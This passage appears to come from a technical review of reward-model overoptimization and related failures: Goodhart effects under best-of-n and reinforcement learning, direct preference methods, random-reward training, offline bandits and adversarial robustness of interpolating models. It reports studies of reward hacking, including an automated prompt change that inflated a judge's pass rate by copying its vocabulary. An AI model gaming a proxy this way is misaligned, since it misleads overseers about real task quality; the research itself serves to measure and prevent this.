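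They optimized in two ways. Best-of-n draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, so a larger n means greater selection strength. In reinforcement learning, more optimization meant more training time. To put both on one scale, they used d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. For best-of-n the KL divergence is

log n − (n − 1)/n

which is about 1.4 for the best of 10, 5.9 for the best of 1,000 and 10 for the best of 60,000. In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, it grew roughly as the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to training time.

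With both methods, the proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose and then fell. Two formulas, each with two positive coefficients a and b, described the gold score well. The table gives each formula and, calculated from it, where the gold score peaks and where it falls back to zero.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gold score | d(a − bd) | d(a − b log d) |
| Slope | a − 2bd | a − b − b log d |
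| Distance d at the peak | a/(2b) | e^(a/b − 1) |
| Height of the peak | a²/(4b) | b·e^(a/b − 1) |
| Distance at which the whole gain is lost | a/b | e^(a/b) |

The gain falls to zero at twice the peak distance for best-of-n and at about 2.7 times the peak distance for reinforcement learning. KL divergence is the square of d, so the corresponding multiples of KL divergence are 4 and about 7.4. (A caption in the paper gives a/(2b) as the maximum gold score, but it is the distance at which the score peaks.) Both slopes keep falling as d grows, so under either formula the score cannot rise again once it starts to fall.

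Best-of-n can take an enormous number of samples to lose its whole gain in gold score. If a were 1 and b were 0.2, the gold score would peak at a KL divergence of 6.25, or about 1,400 samples, and return to zero at a KL divergence of 25, or about 200 billion samples. Reinforcement learning can reach the same KL divergence with much less compute.

A formula with two coefficients can produce only a limited range of shapes, so the absence of a second rise means little unless the data follow the formula far past the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers, then ran the experiment up to 60,000, and the formula predicted the new results accurately. They also fitted both formulas to data from small distances and checked them at larger ones. They acknowledge that the reinforcement learning formula probably fails near zero, where its slope is infinite.

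The smooth curve is an average over many questions, and the gold score can jump around on a single question. Gao and colleagues print one set of answers that a proxy with 12 million parameters chose for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

| n | Chosen answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A rambling answer about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
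| 30 | Something for stirring liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Here the gold score rises, falls and rises again, but this is one draw of answers to one question. The gold model also scored the pothole above the right answer, the sponge. It is itself a proxy for human judgment, and Gao and colleagues list the remaining gap between labels and what people want as the main thing their experiment leaves out.

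### Reward-model size, reward data and policy size

Larger reward models gave higher gold scores. In reinforcement learning, the same coefficient a fit reward models of every size, and only b changed, falling as the models grew. With a = 1, reducing b from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak gold score from a KL divergence of about 20 to about 106 and raises it from 1.8 to 3.1. The trend was smooth, with no bump at any size that would suggest double descent. This is unsurprising, because the reward models normally made only one pass over their comparisons and had little chance to memorize them.

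More comparisons also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimization. With fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size were hardly better than chance. Gao and colleagues wondered whether those models simply needed more training steps, so they compared four passes over the same comparisons with one pass over four times as many. The four passes did not change the gold score at all, while the larger dataset improved it substantially. The reward models' loss on held-out comparisons, averaged over sizes, shows the same difference:

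| Training data for the reward model | Held-out loss |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.693 |
| 2,000 comparisons, one pass | 0.686 |
| 2,000 comparisons, four passes | 0.684 |
| 8,000 comparisons, one pass | 0.655 |

Some of the harm therefore came from estimation error, which shrinks with more data but not with longer training on the same data. Four passes are far too few to rule out a late second descent like the one seen in image classifiers after thousands of epochs, but these results show no sign of one.

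Lambert describes a different check for estimation error, which Anthropic used. Anthropic split its preference data in half, trained a 52-billion-parameter preference model on each half, and optimized a chatbot against one model while scoring it with both. A gap between the two scores reveals errors specific to one half of the data. But if the people who supplied the comparisons consistently preferred long answers, both models would learn that preference and the scores would not reveal it.

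The size of the policy, the language model being optimized, mattered much less. Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger one started with a higher gold score and gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same. Two sizes are too few to conclude that a policy's capacity never matters, especially since Pan and colleagues had found sudden failures as agents grew. Only a sufficiently capable agent could exploit the faults in Pan and colleagues' rewards, whereas a chatbot of either size can produce answers that a small reward model overrates.

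Adding a KL penalty to the reward did not improve the gold score at any given KL divergence either. It only made training converge sooner, much as early stopping would. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings. They also caution against using KL divergence to compare methods. Reinforcement learning reached a much higher KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, but when they plotted gold score against proxy score, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

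### Why ordinary random error cannot explain the downturn

Gao and colleagues considered whether the optimizer's curse could explain the falling gold score. When the goal and an independent error are both normally distributed, harder selection inflates the proxy score but never lowers the goal, as in the earlier best-of-n example. They proved nearly the same result for error that isn't normal but stays within narrow limits. The gold score fell, so either the error didn't meet these assumptions or something other than random error was involved.

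The assumptions can fail if the error is heavy-tailed or if it varies more for bad answers. Kwa and colleagues measured mostly light-tailed scores, which is some evidence against heavy-tailed error. Gao and colleagues prefer another explanation, the extremal variant of Goodhart's law. In their example, longer answers are better throughout the reward model's training data, so the model learns to always score them higher. Optimization then produces answers so long that extra length stops making them better. Gao and colleagues attribute the coefficient a mainly to random error and b mainly to failures of this kind. This is an interpretation of the curves, since they did not measure how much the winning answers differed from the training data.

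An experiment in *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) gives it some support. A second network is trained to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers, so its predictions are worse on unusual ones. The method treats the prediction error as a measure of uncertainty and subtracts it from the reward before choosing the best of n answers. As n grew, the performance of ordinary best-of-n rose and then fell as usual, while the penalized version kept improving. Unusual answers evidently caused much of the decline. However, the penalty would also help if the reward model's scores for unusual answers were only noisier, not systematically too high.

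### Overoptimization without a separate reward model

Some newer methods skip the reward model. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, trains the language model directly on the comparisons, making the preferred answer more probable and the rejected one less probable relative to the starting model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO and two relatives, IPO and SLiC, which use different loss functions. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using seven strengths of KL constraint, and used GPT-4 to judge how often the models' summaries beat those in the dataset.

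The win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence increased. Under the looser constraints, most runs did best within the first quarter of the data and then got worse. The model had not yet seen any comparison twice, so the decline was not overfitting from repeated passes over the data. The reinforcement learning formula of Gao and colleagues fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. A quadratic in d, the shape of their best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula, so the data don't favor either. Both formulas turn down only once.

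Model size mattered more here. The smallest model showed overoptimization almost immediately, while the largest was less prone to it and, with IPO, showed little or none. This doesn't conflict with the weak effect of policy size that Gao and colleagues found, because in direct methods the language model is also the reward model, so enlarging one enlarges the other.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to the finite set of comparisons, which leaves most possible answers unrated. Their simplest example has three answers and two votes, one for the first answer over the second and one for the second over the first. A model that gives each of those two answers a probability of one half minimizes the DPO loss, but so does a model that gives nearly all the probability to the third answer, which nobody has judged. In a small simulated task with a single comparison, all three methods moved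 substantial probability to answers not in the data.

As in overparameterized regression, having many solutions that fit equally well does not prevent a bad outcome unless training has an implicit bias toward the good ones. Training measurements also did not show which solutions were good. For DPO and SLiC, accuracy on the comparisons had little or no relationship with the win rate. For IPO, the relationship was weak and came entirely from larger models being better at both.

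### Whether the goal can rise a second time

Optimizing a flawed proxy harder does not always make the true outcome worse. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives the example of a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. The constant shifts every score but preserves the ranking, so harder selection always helps. The paper also reports a weak Goodhart effect in a real system, where an automated prompt change raised a judge's pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system's precision at its actual task, finding defects, stayed the same.

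In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) list four possible shapes for the true reward as optimization increases: steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, a fall followed by a rise, and immediate decline. They call the third "reward grokking". They also state a theorem that, for best-of-n and similar methods, the average of any bounded true reward has at most one turning point. This would rule out a second rise in best-of-n, but the theorem is false as stated, as a simple counterexample shows.

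Rank all possible answers by proxy score, and suppose that the good ones, with a true reward of 1, are those between the 50th and 90th percentiles and those above the 99.9th. All the others have a true reward of 0. The best of n answers falls below a given percentile only if all n answers do, so its average true reward is

0.9ⁿ − 0.5ⁿ + 1 − 0.999ⁿ

| n | 1 | 3 | 45 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
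| Average true reward | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.63 | 0.99 |

In the counterexample, the true reward rises, collapses and then climbs well above its first peak. The proof wrongly applies a result about fixed functions to a function that changes with n. Its conclusion is guaranteed only if the true reward, plotted against the proxy score, changes direction at most once, and in the counterexample it changes direction several times.

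With some proxies, answer quality could conceivably fall and then rise again as selection gets stronger. For example, a grader might give high marks to long, confident nonsense and the highest marks only to complete proofs. Moderate selection would then pick the nonsense, and extreme selection would pick the proofs. This second rise would depend on how the proxy ranks the top answers, not on an interpolation threshold, and a developer could rely on it only if they already knew that those answers were good.

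Khalaf and colleagues did not find a second rise in true reward in their own experiments. They took 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts and trained small proxies on the preferences of a larger reward model, in some cases with a quarter of the labels wrong. In some runs the true reward rose and then fell, and in others the proxy conflicted with the true reward from the start. Gao and colleagues and Rafailov and colleagues also report no second rise in their averaged results. A second rise is still mathematically possible, but none of these studies reports measuring one.

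The mistake in the theorem matters in practice because Khalaf and colleagues offer an algorithm that uses a sample of true rewards to find the value of n where the slope is zero, assuming there is only one. In the counterexample the slope is zero near n = 3 and again near n = 45, so the algorithm could return the second value, which is the worst choice available. Plotting the whole curve on the same sample would show which is which. Their other remedy is to choose among the n answers at random, with probabilities that increase with the proxy score. When they built a proxy that was wrong only about its top 5% of answers, a tuned version of this rule gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n from roughly n = 50 onward. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) notes that most algorithms that search for good answers, such as Monte Carlo tree search, assume the reward is exact.

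Fresh feedback offers a more dependable route to further improvement. Gao and colleagues calculated what would happen if developers divided a run of total distance d into k equal rounds and trained a new reward model before each one. If a and b stay the same in every round and the distances add up, the final gold score is

d(a − b log d + b log k)

The peak is then k times as far away and k times as high as with a single reward model. Under these assumptions, a run that had passed its peak would start to improve again as soon as the reward model was replaced with a new one. Gao and colleagues did not test this, and they expect the formula to fail when the rounds become very short. Rafailov and colleagues cite later work in which collecting new data during training was critical to better performance.

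Wahi distinguishes a model adapting to a fixed evaluator from a model adapting to an evaluator that developers have repaired. In the second case the proxy has changed, so a recovery would come from new information about the goal and would not show that optimizing the old proxy harder had worked.

### One math problem, a million attempts

The strongest evidence that training can keep helping after the proxy has reached its maximum comes from rewards that a program can check. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model earns a reward of 1 if its final answer to a question matches the stored one, and 0 otherwise. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model specialized in mathematics, on a single problem. The model's accuracy on MATH500, a standard set of 500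 problems, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%. Training on 1,209 problems, including that one, gave the same result.

One of the training problems asks for the wind speed that puts a given pressure on a sail. The problem isn't hard, and the untrained model usually got as far as the last step, finding the cube root of 2,048. It answered 12.7 in 57.8% of its attempts. The reference answer, 12.8, is slightly wrong. Each training step used 1,024 attempts at the problem, and training accuracy approached 100% within 100 steps.

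Test accuracy kept rising after that. With the sail problem, average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose by 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540. With a geometry problem, it rose by 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. After more than a million attempts, the model overfit, filling its reasoning on the training problem with multilingual gibberish around the correct calculation. Its reasoning on test problems stayed readable, and its accuracy on MATH500 was still 74%.

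This resembles grokking, but weight decay made almost no difference. Much of the late improvement depended on an entropy bonus, a term in the training objective that favors varied output. Without it, Wang and colleagues saw little improvement after step 150. The algorithm compares each answer's reward with the average for its group of eight, so when all eight are correct, the reward provides no learning signal. The entropy bonus still applies then, so it acts as a second objective, as weight decay can in grokking.

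The entropy bonus also helped when training used no reward. The table shows how the stored answer to the sail problem affected the best MATH500 score reached during training.

| Training signal | Best MATH500 accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 36.0% |
| Reward for 12.8, the stored answer | 74.8% |
| Reward for 12.7, the correct answer | 73.4% |
| Reward for 929725, which the model never gave | 64.4% |
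| Entropy bonus only | 63.4% |
| Reward for 4, which the model learned to give | 57.0% |

Only the last row fits Goodhart's law. The model successfully optimized a wrong reward and ended up worse than when it was given a wrong reward it could never earn. It still finished far above its starting point.

The late gains are compatible with the results on reward models. The checker and the benchmarks both measure whether answers to mathematics problems are correct, so the discrepancy here is mostly estimation error, with little misspecification apart from the slightly wrong label. The late gains were not a second rise, because they did not follow a decline. They also did not appear on the larger training set, where test performance began to drop before training accuracy had leveled off. A follow-up, *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026), reports that one well-chosen mathematics problem can also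 improve results in physics, chemistry and biology, which suggests that training brings out abilities the model already has.

### Random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested an extreme version of this suggestion by rewarding answers at random. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a larger model from the same family, with several kinds of reward. Before training, its accuracy on MATH-500 (the same benchmark) was 49.4%.

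| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| The correct answer, with only one training problem | 26.0 |
| A plausible wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

No policy can earn more than half the available reward on average when a fair coin decides it, so something other than optimizing a proxy must have raised the score in the fifth row. Shao and colleagues noticed that this model often reasons by writing Python code, which it cannot run. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, while answers without it were right 28.0% of the time. Training with any of the spurious rewards increased the share of answers with code from 65% to around 90% or more.

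The gains mostly did not carry over to two other model families, Llama and OLMo, whose scores changed little or fell. Training on a single problem also often failed to help those models. On AIME 2025, a competition held after the developers collected the models' training data, weak and spurious rewards changed the Qwen model's score by −0.4 to 4.5 points, and correct rewards did clearly better.

Researchers still disagree about the cause. A later version of *Spurious Rewards* attributes the effect to clipping, a rule that limits how far each update can change an answer's probability. Clipping introduces a bias that can strengthen the model's existing tendencies, even when the reward carries no information. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that training instead triggers the recall of memorized answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this literature, cites supporting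 evidence that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. On a benchmark that the Qwen model could not have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. The review also describes a third group of researchers, who find the clipping bias too small to matter and attribute the gains to the strength of the starting model.

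The results are also in dispute. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports that random rewards gave no consistent improvement and sometimes did harm. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu object that reinforcement learning should at least beat a better prompt without training, and that some reported gains are measured from a baseline that is too low. However, *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) finds that random rewards can also improve models other than Qwen. A version of OLMo-2 was trained on random tokens preceded by an instruction to solve a math problem, with rewards set by coin toss. Its score on held-out problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. A Llama model showed the same pattern. The results were very different without the instruction, so the prompt was probably bringing out an ability that random updates then made more reliable.

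A rising test score during reward training is therefore weak evidence that the reward is a good proxy, or that optimizing it caused the improvement. A run with random rewards can serve as a control. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, correct rewards gained 7.7 points more than random rewards when training used the full dataset, and 4.6 points more when it used a single problem.

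## Inputs and actions the training data did not represent

Double descent curves plot the average error on new examples from the same source as the training data. An optimizer that searches for high scores does not sample from that source. Suppose a network predicts the quality of engineering designs accurately, except for one design in 1,000, which it overrates by 10 points. Its mean squared error is only 0.1. But if an engineer uses it to pick the best of 10,000 designs whose true quality varies by only a few points, the engineer will almost certainly pick an overrated one. A larger network that overrated the same designs by 7 points would have about half the mean squared error, and the search would still pick one of them.

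### Learning from logged decisions

A hospital's records show how each patient fared under the treatment they received, but not how they would have fared under another. Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021) asked in *Offline Contextual Bandits with Overparameterized Models* whether overparameterized models can learn good decisions from records like these. Each record contains a context x (the patient), an action a (the treatment), its reward r (how the patient fared), and the probability p with which the earlier decision-maker chose that action. A policy chooses an action for each context, and the goal is a high average reward.

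They compared two methods. Value-based learning trains a network to predict the reward of each action, then takes the action with the highest prediction. Policy-based learning trains the policy directly to maximize

average over the records of r × π(a|x) / p

where π(a|x) is the probability that the new policy takes the logged action. Dividing by p compensates for actions that the log rarely contains. For any fixed policy, this estimate is correct on average, so the proxy has no misspecification.

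A flexible policy can still exploit it. Suppose action A always pays 1, action B always pays 2, and the earlier decision-maker chose between them by tossing a coin.

| Policy | Estimated reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always take B | 2 | 2 |
| On each logged context, repeat the logged action | 3 | 1.5 |

All the rewards are positive, so making a logged action more likely always raises the estimate. A policy that can treat every context separately therefore repeats the logged action in each one, and its estimated reward is higher than any policy could achieve.

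Brandfonbrener and colleagues call an objective action-stable at a context if a single prediction is optimal whichever action the log contains. Value-based learning is action-stable. If action A has a reward of 1 and action B has a reward of 2, predicting those rewards is optimal whichever action was logged. The policy-based objective is not action-stable in this example, because it favors whichever action was logged. Subtracting 1.5 from every reward would make it stable, because A's reward would be negative and B's positive. In general, though, the amount subtracted has to separate the best action's reward from all the others in every context, and finding it is about as hard as learning the rewards.

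Regret is the shortfall from the best policy's reward. For two actions, Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that on the training contexts a policy that maximizes the objective exactly has

expected regret ≥ τ × average of u(x) × gap(x)

Here each action has probability at least τ in the log, u(x) is the probability that the objective is unstable at x, and gap(x) is the difference between the two actions' expected rewards. In the example, the bound is 0.5 × 1 × 1 = 0.5, which is what the copying policy loses. The bound doesn't depend on model size, so adding capacity beyond interpolation can't fix the decisions in these contexts. The bound also rises as the logged choices become more evenly random, even though such a log contains more information about the actions.

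For value-based learning, they prove an upper limit instead:

regret ≤ (2/√τ) × √(mean squared error of the predicted rewards)

Any guarantee for overparameterized regression, including the benign overfitting theorem, therefore becomes a guarantee about decisions. The factor 1/√τ allows for prediction errors concentrated on rarely logged actions, which the new policy might take often. With a mean squared error of 0.01, the limit is 0.28 if each of two actions was logged half the time, but 2 if one of them was logged only 1% of the time. If some action was never logged, the theorem guarantees nothing. A reward model is in a similar position when training leads to answers unlike those in its comparison data.

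Bad decisions on the training contexts need not carry over to new ones, but with a nearest-neighbor rule they do. In the example, the rule's regret stays at 0.5 however much data it has, but would be zero if the log recorded the rewards of both actions. Benign overfitting relies on correct labels outweighing wrong ones nearby, but here the "labels" are equally likely to favor either action, so there is no correct majority. The failure is also hard to classify as either estimation error or misspecification. The estimate for any fixed policy becomes exact with enough data, but the regret never shrinks because the rule can always fit every new record.

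Brandfonbrener and colleagues found the same difference in neural networks. They trained networks with 512 hidden units on 100 records, each with two possible actions and rewards that depended linearly on the context. When they kept the contexts and rewards but redrew the logged actions 20 times, policy-based learning produced very different policies, while the value-based policies hardly changed. They also measured bandit error, the reward lost by seeing only the logged action's reward instead of the rewards for both actions. Across 50 datasets, bandit error was essentially zero for value-based learning and high for policy-based learning.

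One experiment turned CIFAR-10 into a decision problem with ten actions, one for each label, and a reward of 1 for the right label and 0 for the others. Subtracting 0.1 from every reward makes the policy-based objective stable, and adding 0.1 makes it unstable, although neither change affects which policy is best. A ResNet-18 trained on the unstable version had a large bandit error. Value-based learning did best when the logged labels were uniformly random, but the stable policy-based version roughly matched it on a log from an earlier study. Most earlier experiments used rewards of 0 and 1, which tended to hide the problem because subtracting any constant between 0 and 1 makes the objective stable.

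The CIFAR-10 results come from a single run of each method. For neural networks, the failure on new contexts is a conjecture supported by experiments. Brandfonbrener and colleagues note that policy-based learning might do better if the log omits some actions, if unrecorded factors influenced the logged choices, if actions are continuous, or if the models are small and misspecified. They expect the problem to persist in tasks with many steps but did not test this.

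### Double descent in reinforcement learning

In a longer task, each action also affects which situations, or states, come next. Many agents therefore learn to estimate a state's value, the total reward they can expect from then on, with later rewards counting for less. In *On Double Descent in Reinforcement Learning with LSTD and Random Features*, Brellmann, Berthier and colleagues (2023) found double descent in these estimates. They used a linear model on random features and measured its Bellman error, which is large when a state's estimated value disagrees with the next reward plus the discounted value of the next state.

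The interpolation threshold in this setting depends on the number of distinct states visited, not the number of observations. In a simulated taxi task, 5,000 recorded moves covered 310 of the 356 states. The error over all states peaked at about 310 parameters and then fell. The error on the recorded moves was already close to its minimum at that point and stayed low as parameters were added. A stronger penalty on the coefficients removed the peak. In another simulation, the peak shrank as the data covered more of the states and disappeared when it covered all of them.

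The peak thus comes from states missing from the training data. The experiments don't establish whether a larger model solves the problem of unfamiliar states, because they keep the policy fixed and weight the error in each state by how often that policy visits it. An agent that used the estimates to seek out high-value states would visit different ones, perhaps those whose value the model overestimates most. Brellmann and colleagues leave methods that change the policy to future work.

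*On The Presence of Double-Descent in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Veselý, Todorov and Sabatelli, 2025) reports preliminary evidence from agents that change their policy. The researchers trained networks of five sizes on Frozen-Lake, a small grid game, and tracked policy entropy, which measures how random an agent's choices are. In one network, entropy fell, rose at around episode 3,500 and fell again. This is weak evidence of double descent, because an agent with low entropy may be consistently making bad choices. The researchers did not measure performance in unfamiliar environments, and they describe doing so as a crucial next step.

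### Fitted noise as a target

Sometimes an adversary chooses the inputs. Changes to an image that are too small for a person to notice can make an accurate classifier give the wrong label. A classifier's adversarial error is the share of test inputs that have a wrongly classified point within a fixed distance. In regression, it is the largest squared error within that distance of each test input, averaged over the test inputs.

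An interpolating classifier is wrong at every mislabeled training example, so each of these is a target. Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, prove that with enough data these targets can be within reach of almost every input. In a simple case of their theorem, the data falls into K equally common clusters of radius ρ, each containing a single true class, and each training label is flipped with probability η. If there are at least

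(K/η) × log(K/δ)

training examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ every classifier that fits all the labels has an adversarial error of 100% at distance 2ρ. With 100 clusters, 1% of labels flipped and δ = 1%, about 92,000 examples are enough. By then, every cluster almost certainly contains a mislabeled example, and every other point in the cluster is within 2ρ of it. The classifier's ordinary test error could still be close to zero.

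Sanyal and colleagues built a dataset from copies of one image of a 0 and one of a 1, adding random variation to each copy and flipping some of the labels. Over a range of noise levels, a network that fitted every label had a test error near zero but a much higher adversarial error. With too little variation between copies, the network could not memorize the wrong labels, and both errors stayed low. On the full MNIST dataset, adversarial error rose sharply with label noise, while ordinary test error rose much more slowly.

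Label noise only partly explains why classifiers are fragile. Sanyal and colleagues found mislabeled images in the standard versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10, but they state that removing such labels is not enough to make a network robust. They also blame overly simple boundaries between classes. The harm also depends on the type of label noise. *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (2022) proves a stronger version of their theorem for uniformly random label errors, but finds in experiments that naturally occurring errors do less harm.

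Linear regression shows why a model can be benign on average and fragile at the same time. Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, show that if an adversary can move each input by a distance α, then

α²‖β̂‖² + e ≤ adversarial error ≤ 2(α²‖β̂‖² + e)

where e is the ordinary excess error and ‖β̂‖² is the expected sum of squared fitted coefficients. A model with tiny excess error is therefore fragile if its coefficients are large.

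In the earlier example with 100 training examples and 10,000 weak features used as tags, the fitted noise adds only about 1% of the noise variance to the squared error on new inputs. But the squared coefficients on the weak features add up to about 10 times the noise variance. An adversary who moves each weak feature by about a tenth of its standard deviation, in the direction that raises the prediction, changes the prediction by about one standard deviation of the noise. This makes the squared error from the fitted noise roughly a hundred times larger.

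More data makes this worse. If T is the total variance of the weak features, which is 10 in the example, the squared size of their coefficients is roughly

n × noise variance / T

Benign overfitting requires T to be small compared with n, which makes the fitted coefficients grow without limit at a fixed noise level. Hao and Zhang prove that the minimum-norm solution's excess error then goes to zero while its adversarial error goes to infinity, even though the true rule is robust. Under further conditions, no ridge penalty makes both errors small. Without noise, the fitted coefficients are never larger than the true ones, so the adversarial error stays bounded.

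A different interpolator might do better than the minimum-norm solution, but Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, prove a limit that applies to all of them. For smooth true rules and inputs spread fairly evenly over a d-dimensional unit cube, interpolating noisy answers adds an adversarial error of order

n rᵈ

as long as this is well below 1. The distance r is how far the adversary can move an input, and n rᵈ is roughly the number of training examples within reach. Once it reaches about 1, the error stops shrinking as the data grows. Beyond that, more data increases the error, because the adversary can choose the worst of many noisy examples. With 10,000 examples and r = 0.1, n rᵈ is 100 in two dimensions but only 0.001 in seven.

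In simulations with one input variable, increasing the training set from 80 to 300 examples reduced the adversarial error of a standard smoothing method from 0.191 to 0.121. The adversarial error of an interpolating method, which is optimal by ordinary test error, rose from 1.233 to 2.246.

Peng and Yang also trained a network to predict cars' fuel economy from weight and horsepower. Between epochs 30 and 1,000, its ordinary test error rose by 14%, from 0.595 to 0.681, while its adversarial error rose from 1.313 to 3.042. Adversarial error was lowest at epoch 20, before ordinary error reached its minimum, so stopping at the lowest ordinary error would have been too late to minimize adversarial error. The increase was less pronounced with seven input variables than with two.

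The study concludes that interpolating deep networks cannot be optimally robust. Its theorem covers such networks but gives little indication of how much of an image classifier's fragility comes from interpolation. If images evenly filled a 3,072-dimensional cube, n rᵈ would be negligible for any small r. Real images are much less spread out, and the study's largest network experiment has seven input variables.

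### Overfitting without noise

Fitting the training data exactly can reduce robustness even when every training answer is correct. *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* (Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues, 2021) studies linear regression with more features than examples. In that setting, the minimum-norm solution misses part of the true rule and gives weight to irrelevant directions. The adversary in the study could change inputs only in ways that leave the true answer the same.

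Ordinary test error is the sum of two parts, the missing portion of the true rule and the weight on irrelevant directions. A ridge penalty increases the first part and reduces the second. Without an adversary the two parts count equally, and the best penalty is zero. An adversary makes the irrelevant weight count for more, so the best penalty can be positive. With twice as many features as examples, true coefficients of total size 1 and changes of length up to 0.4, their formula gives:

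| Solution | Ordinary error | Adversarial error |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum-norm | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| With a suitable ridge penalty | 0.52 | 0.75 |

The benefit is small here, and nothing diverges as it does in Hao and Zhang's theorem. Even so, choosing the penalty by ordinary test error would give the less robust model. Donhauser and colleagues also found that shallow networks trained to tell 1s from 3s were more robust when stopped early, even with ambiguous images removed.

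The usual defense is adversarial training, which replaces each training example with its worst altered version. The training loss then measures the right kind of error, but only on the training examples. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that long adversarial training led to robust overfitting, in which the networks' robust test performance became much worse. This happened on house numbers, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Double descent curves still occurred in these networks but did not explain the overfitting. Rice and colleagues tried several other remedies, including regularization and data augmentation, but none alone was significantly better than early stopping.

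Adversarial training makes it harder for a network to memorize wrong labels. Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to 15% of MNIST, and an ordinary network fitted all of them. An adversarially trained network got 997 training examples wrong, and 994 of those had random labels. But about 8,000 of the 60,000 training labels would have been wrong, so it still fitted most of the wrong labels. Adversarially trained networks also tend not to fit correctly labeled but unusual images, which lowers their accuracy on unaltered images. On CIFAR-10, the test accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 95.25% with ordinary training to 81.62% with the strongest adversarial training in the study.

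### Smooth fits need many parameters

These results seem to conflict with a theorem in favor of large models, the law of robustness in Bubeck and Sellke's *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021). It concerns a model's Lipschitz constant L, which is the most its output can change per unit change in its input. A small L guarantees that small changes to the input have small effects. The law states that a model with p parameters that fits n noisy examples in d dimensions more closely than the noise level must have, up to constants and logarithms,

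L ≥ √(nd/p)

The proof uses isoperimetry, a property of many high-dimensional distributions, such as the normal distribution. If the inputs have length about 1, a function with a small L is nearly constant over most of them. The chance that it differs much from its average at a random input is about e^(−d/L²), so the chance that it matches n random labels is about e^(−nd/L²). A family of models with p parameters contains roughly eᵖ noticeably different functions. For one of them to match the labels, p must be at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the law.

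For CIFAR-10, nd is about 154 million. A model with 50,000 parameters, barely enough to interpolate, would have an L of at least about 55, so a change of 2% of the input's length might reverse its answer. Reducing L to 1 would take about 154 million parameters. These figures are illustrative, because they ignore the constants and real images vary in far fewer than 3,072 independent ways.

The law supports part of the case for overparameterization, since a model at the interpolation threshold can't be smooth. But it only sets a minimum for L, which training may not reach. Hao and Zhang's minimum-norm solution has more than enough parameters and still becomes arbitrarily steep. Recent extensions have the same limitation. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) covers models with several outputs and data in which each example depends on the one before, and *A law of robustness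 for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) covers small networks with no limit on the size of their weights.

Two other results show that robust interpolation is possible. Shi, Liu and Cao (2024), in *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?*, construct large networks with almost no adversarial training error that are also robust on new data, provided the classes are well separated. Their proof doesn't show that gradient descent would find such networks, and the ones Rice and colleagues trained evidently lacked this robustness. Chen, Cao and Gu (2021), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, prove that adversarially trained linear classifiers can fit noisy labels and still have nearly optimal adversarial error if the changes to the inputs are moderate. Hao and Zhang attribute this more favorable result to a low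 level of noise.

### Random changes and chosen ones

Large models can cope well with some input changes that were not designed to exploit them. In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the rule linking inputs to answers stays the same, as when a hospital uses a model on patients older than those in its training data. Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington (2021), in *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression*, proved that the variance part of the error falls as a model grows past the interpolation threshold, even when the test inputs have shifted. The difference in error between a harder shift and an easier one also shrinks or stays the same as the model grows. Bias follows the same pattern for one class of shifts, but for others it can rise and fall.

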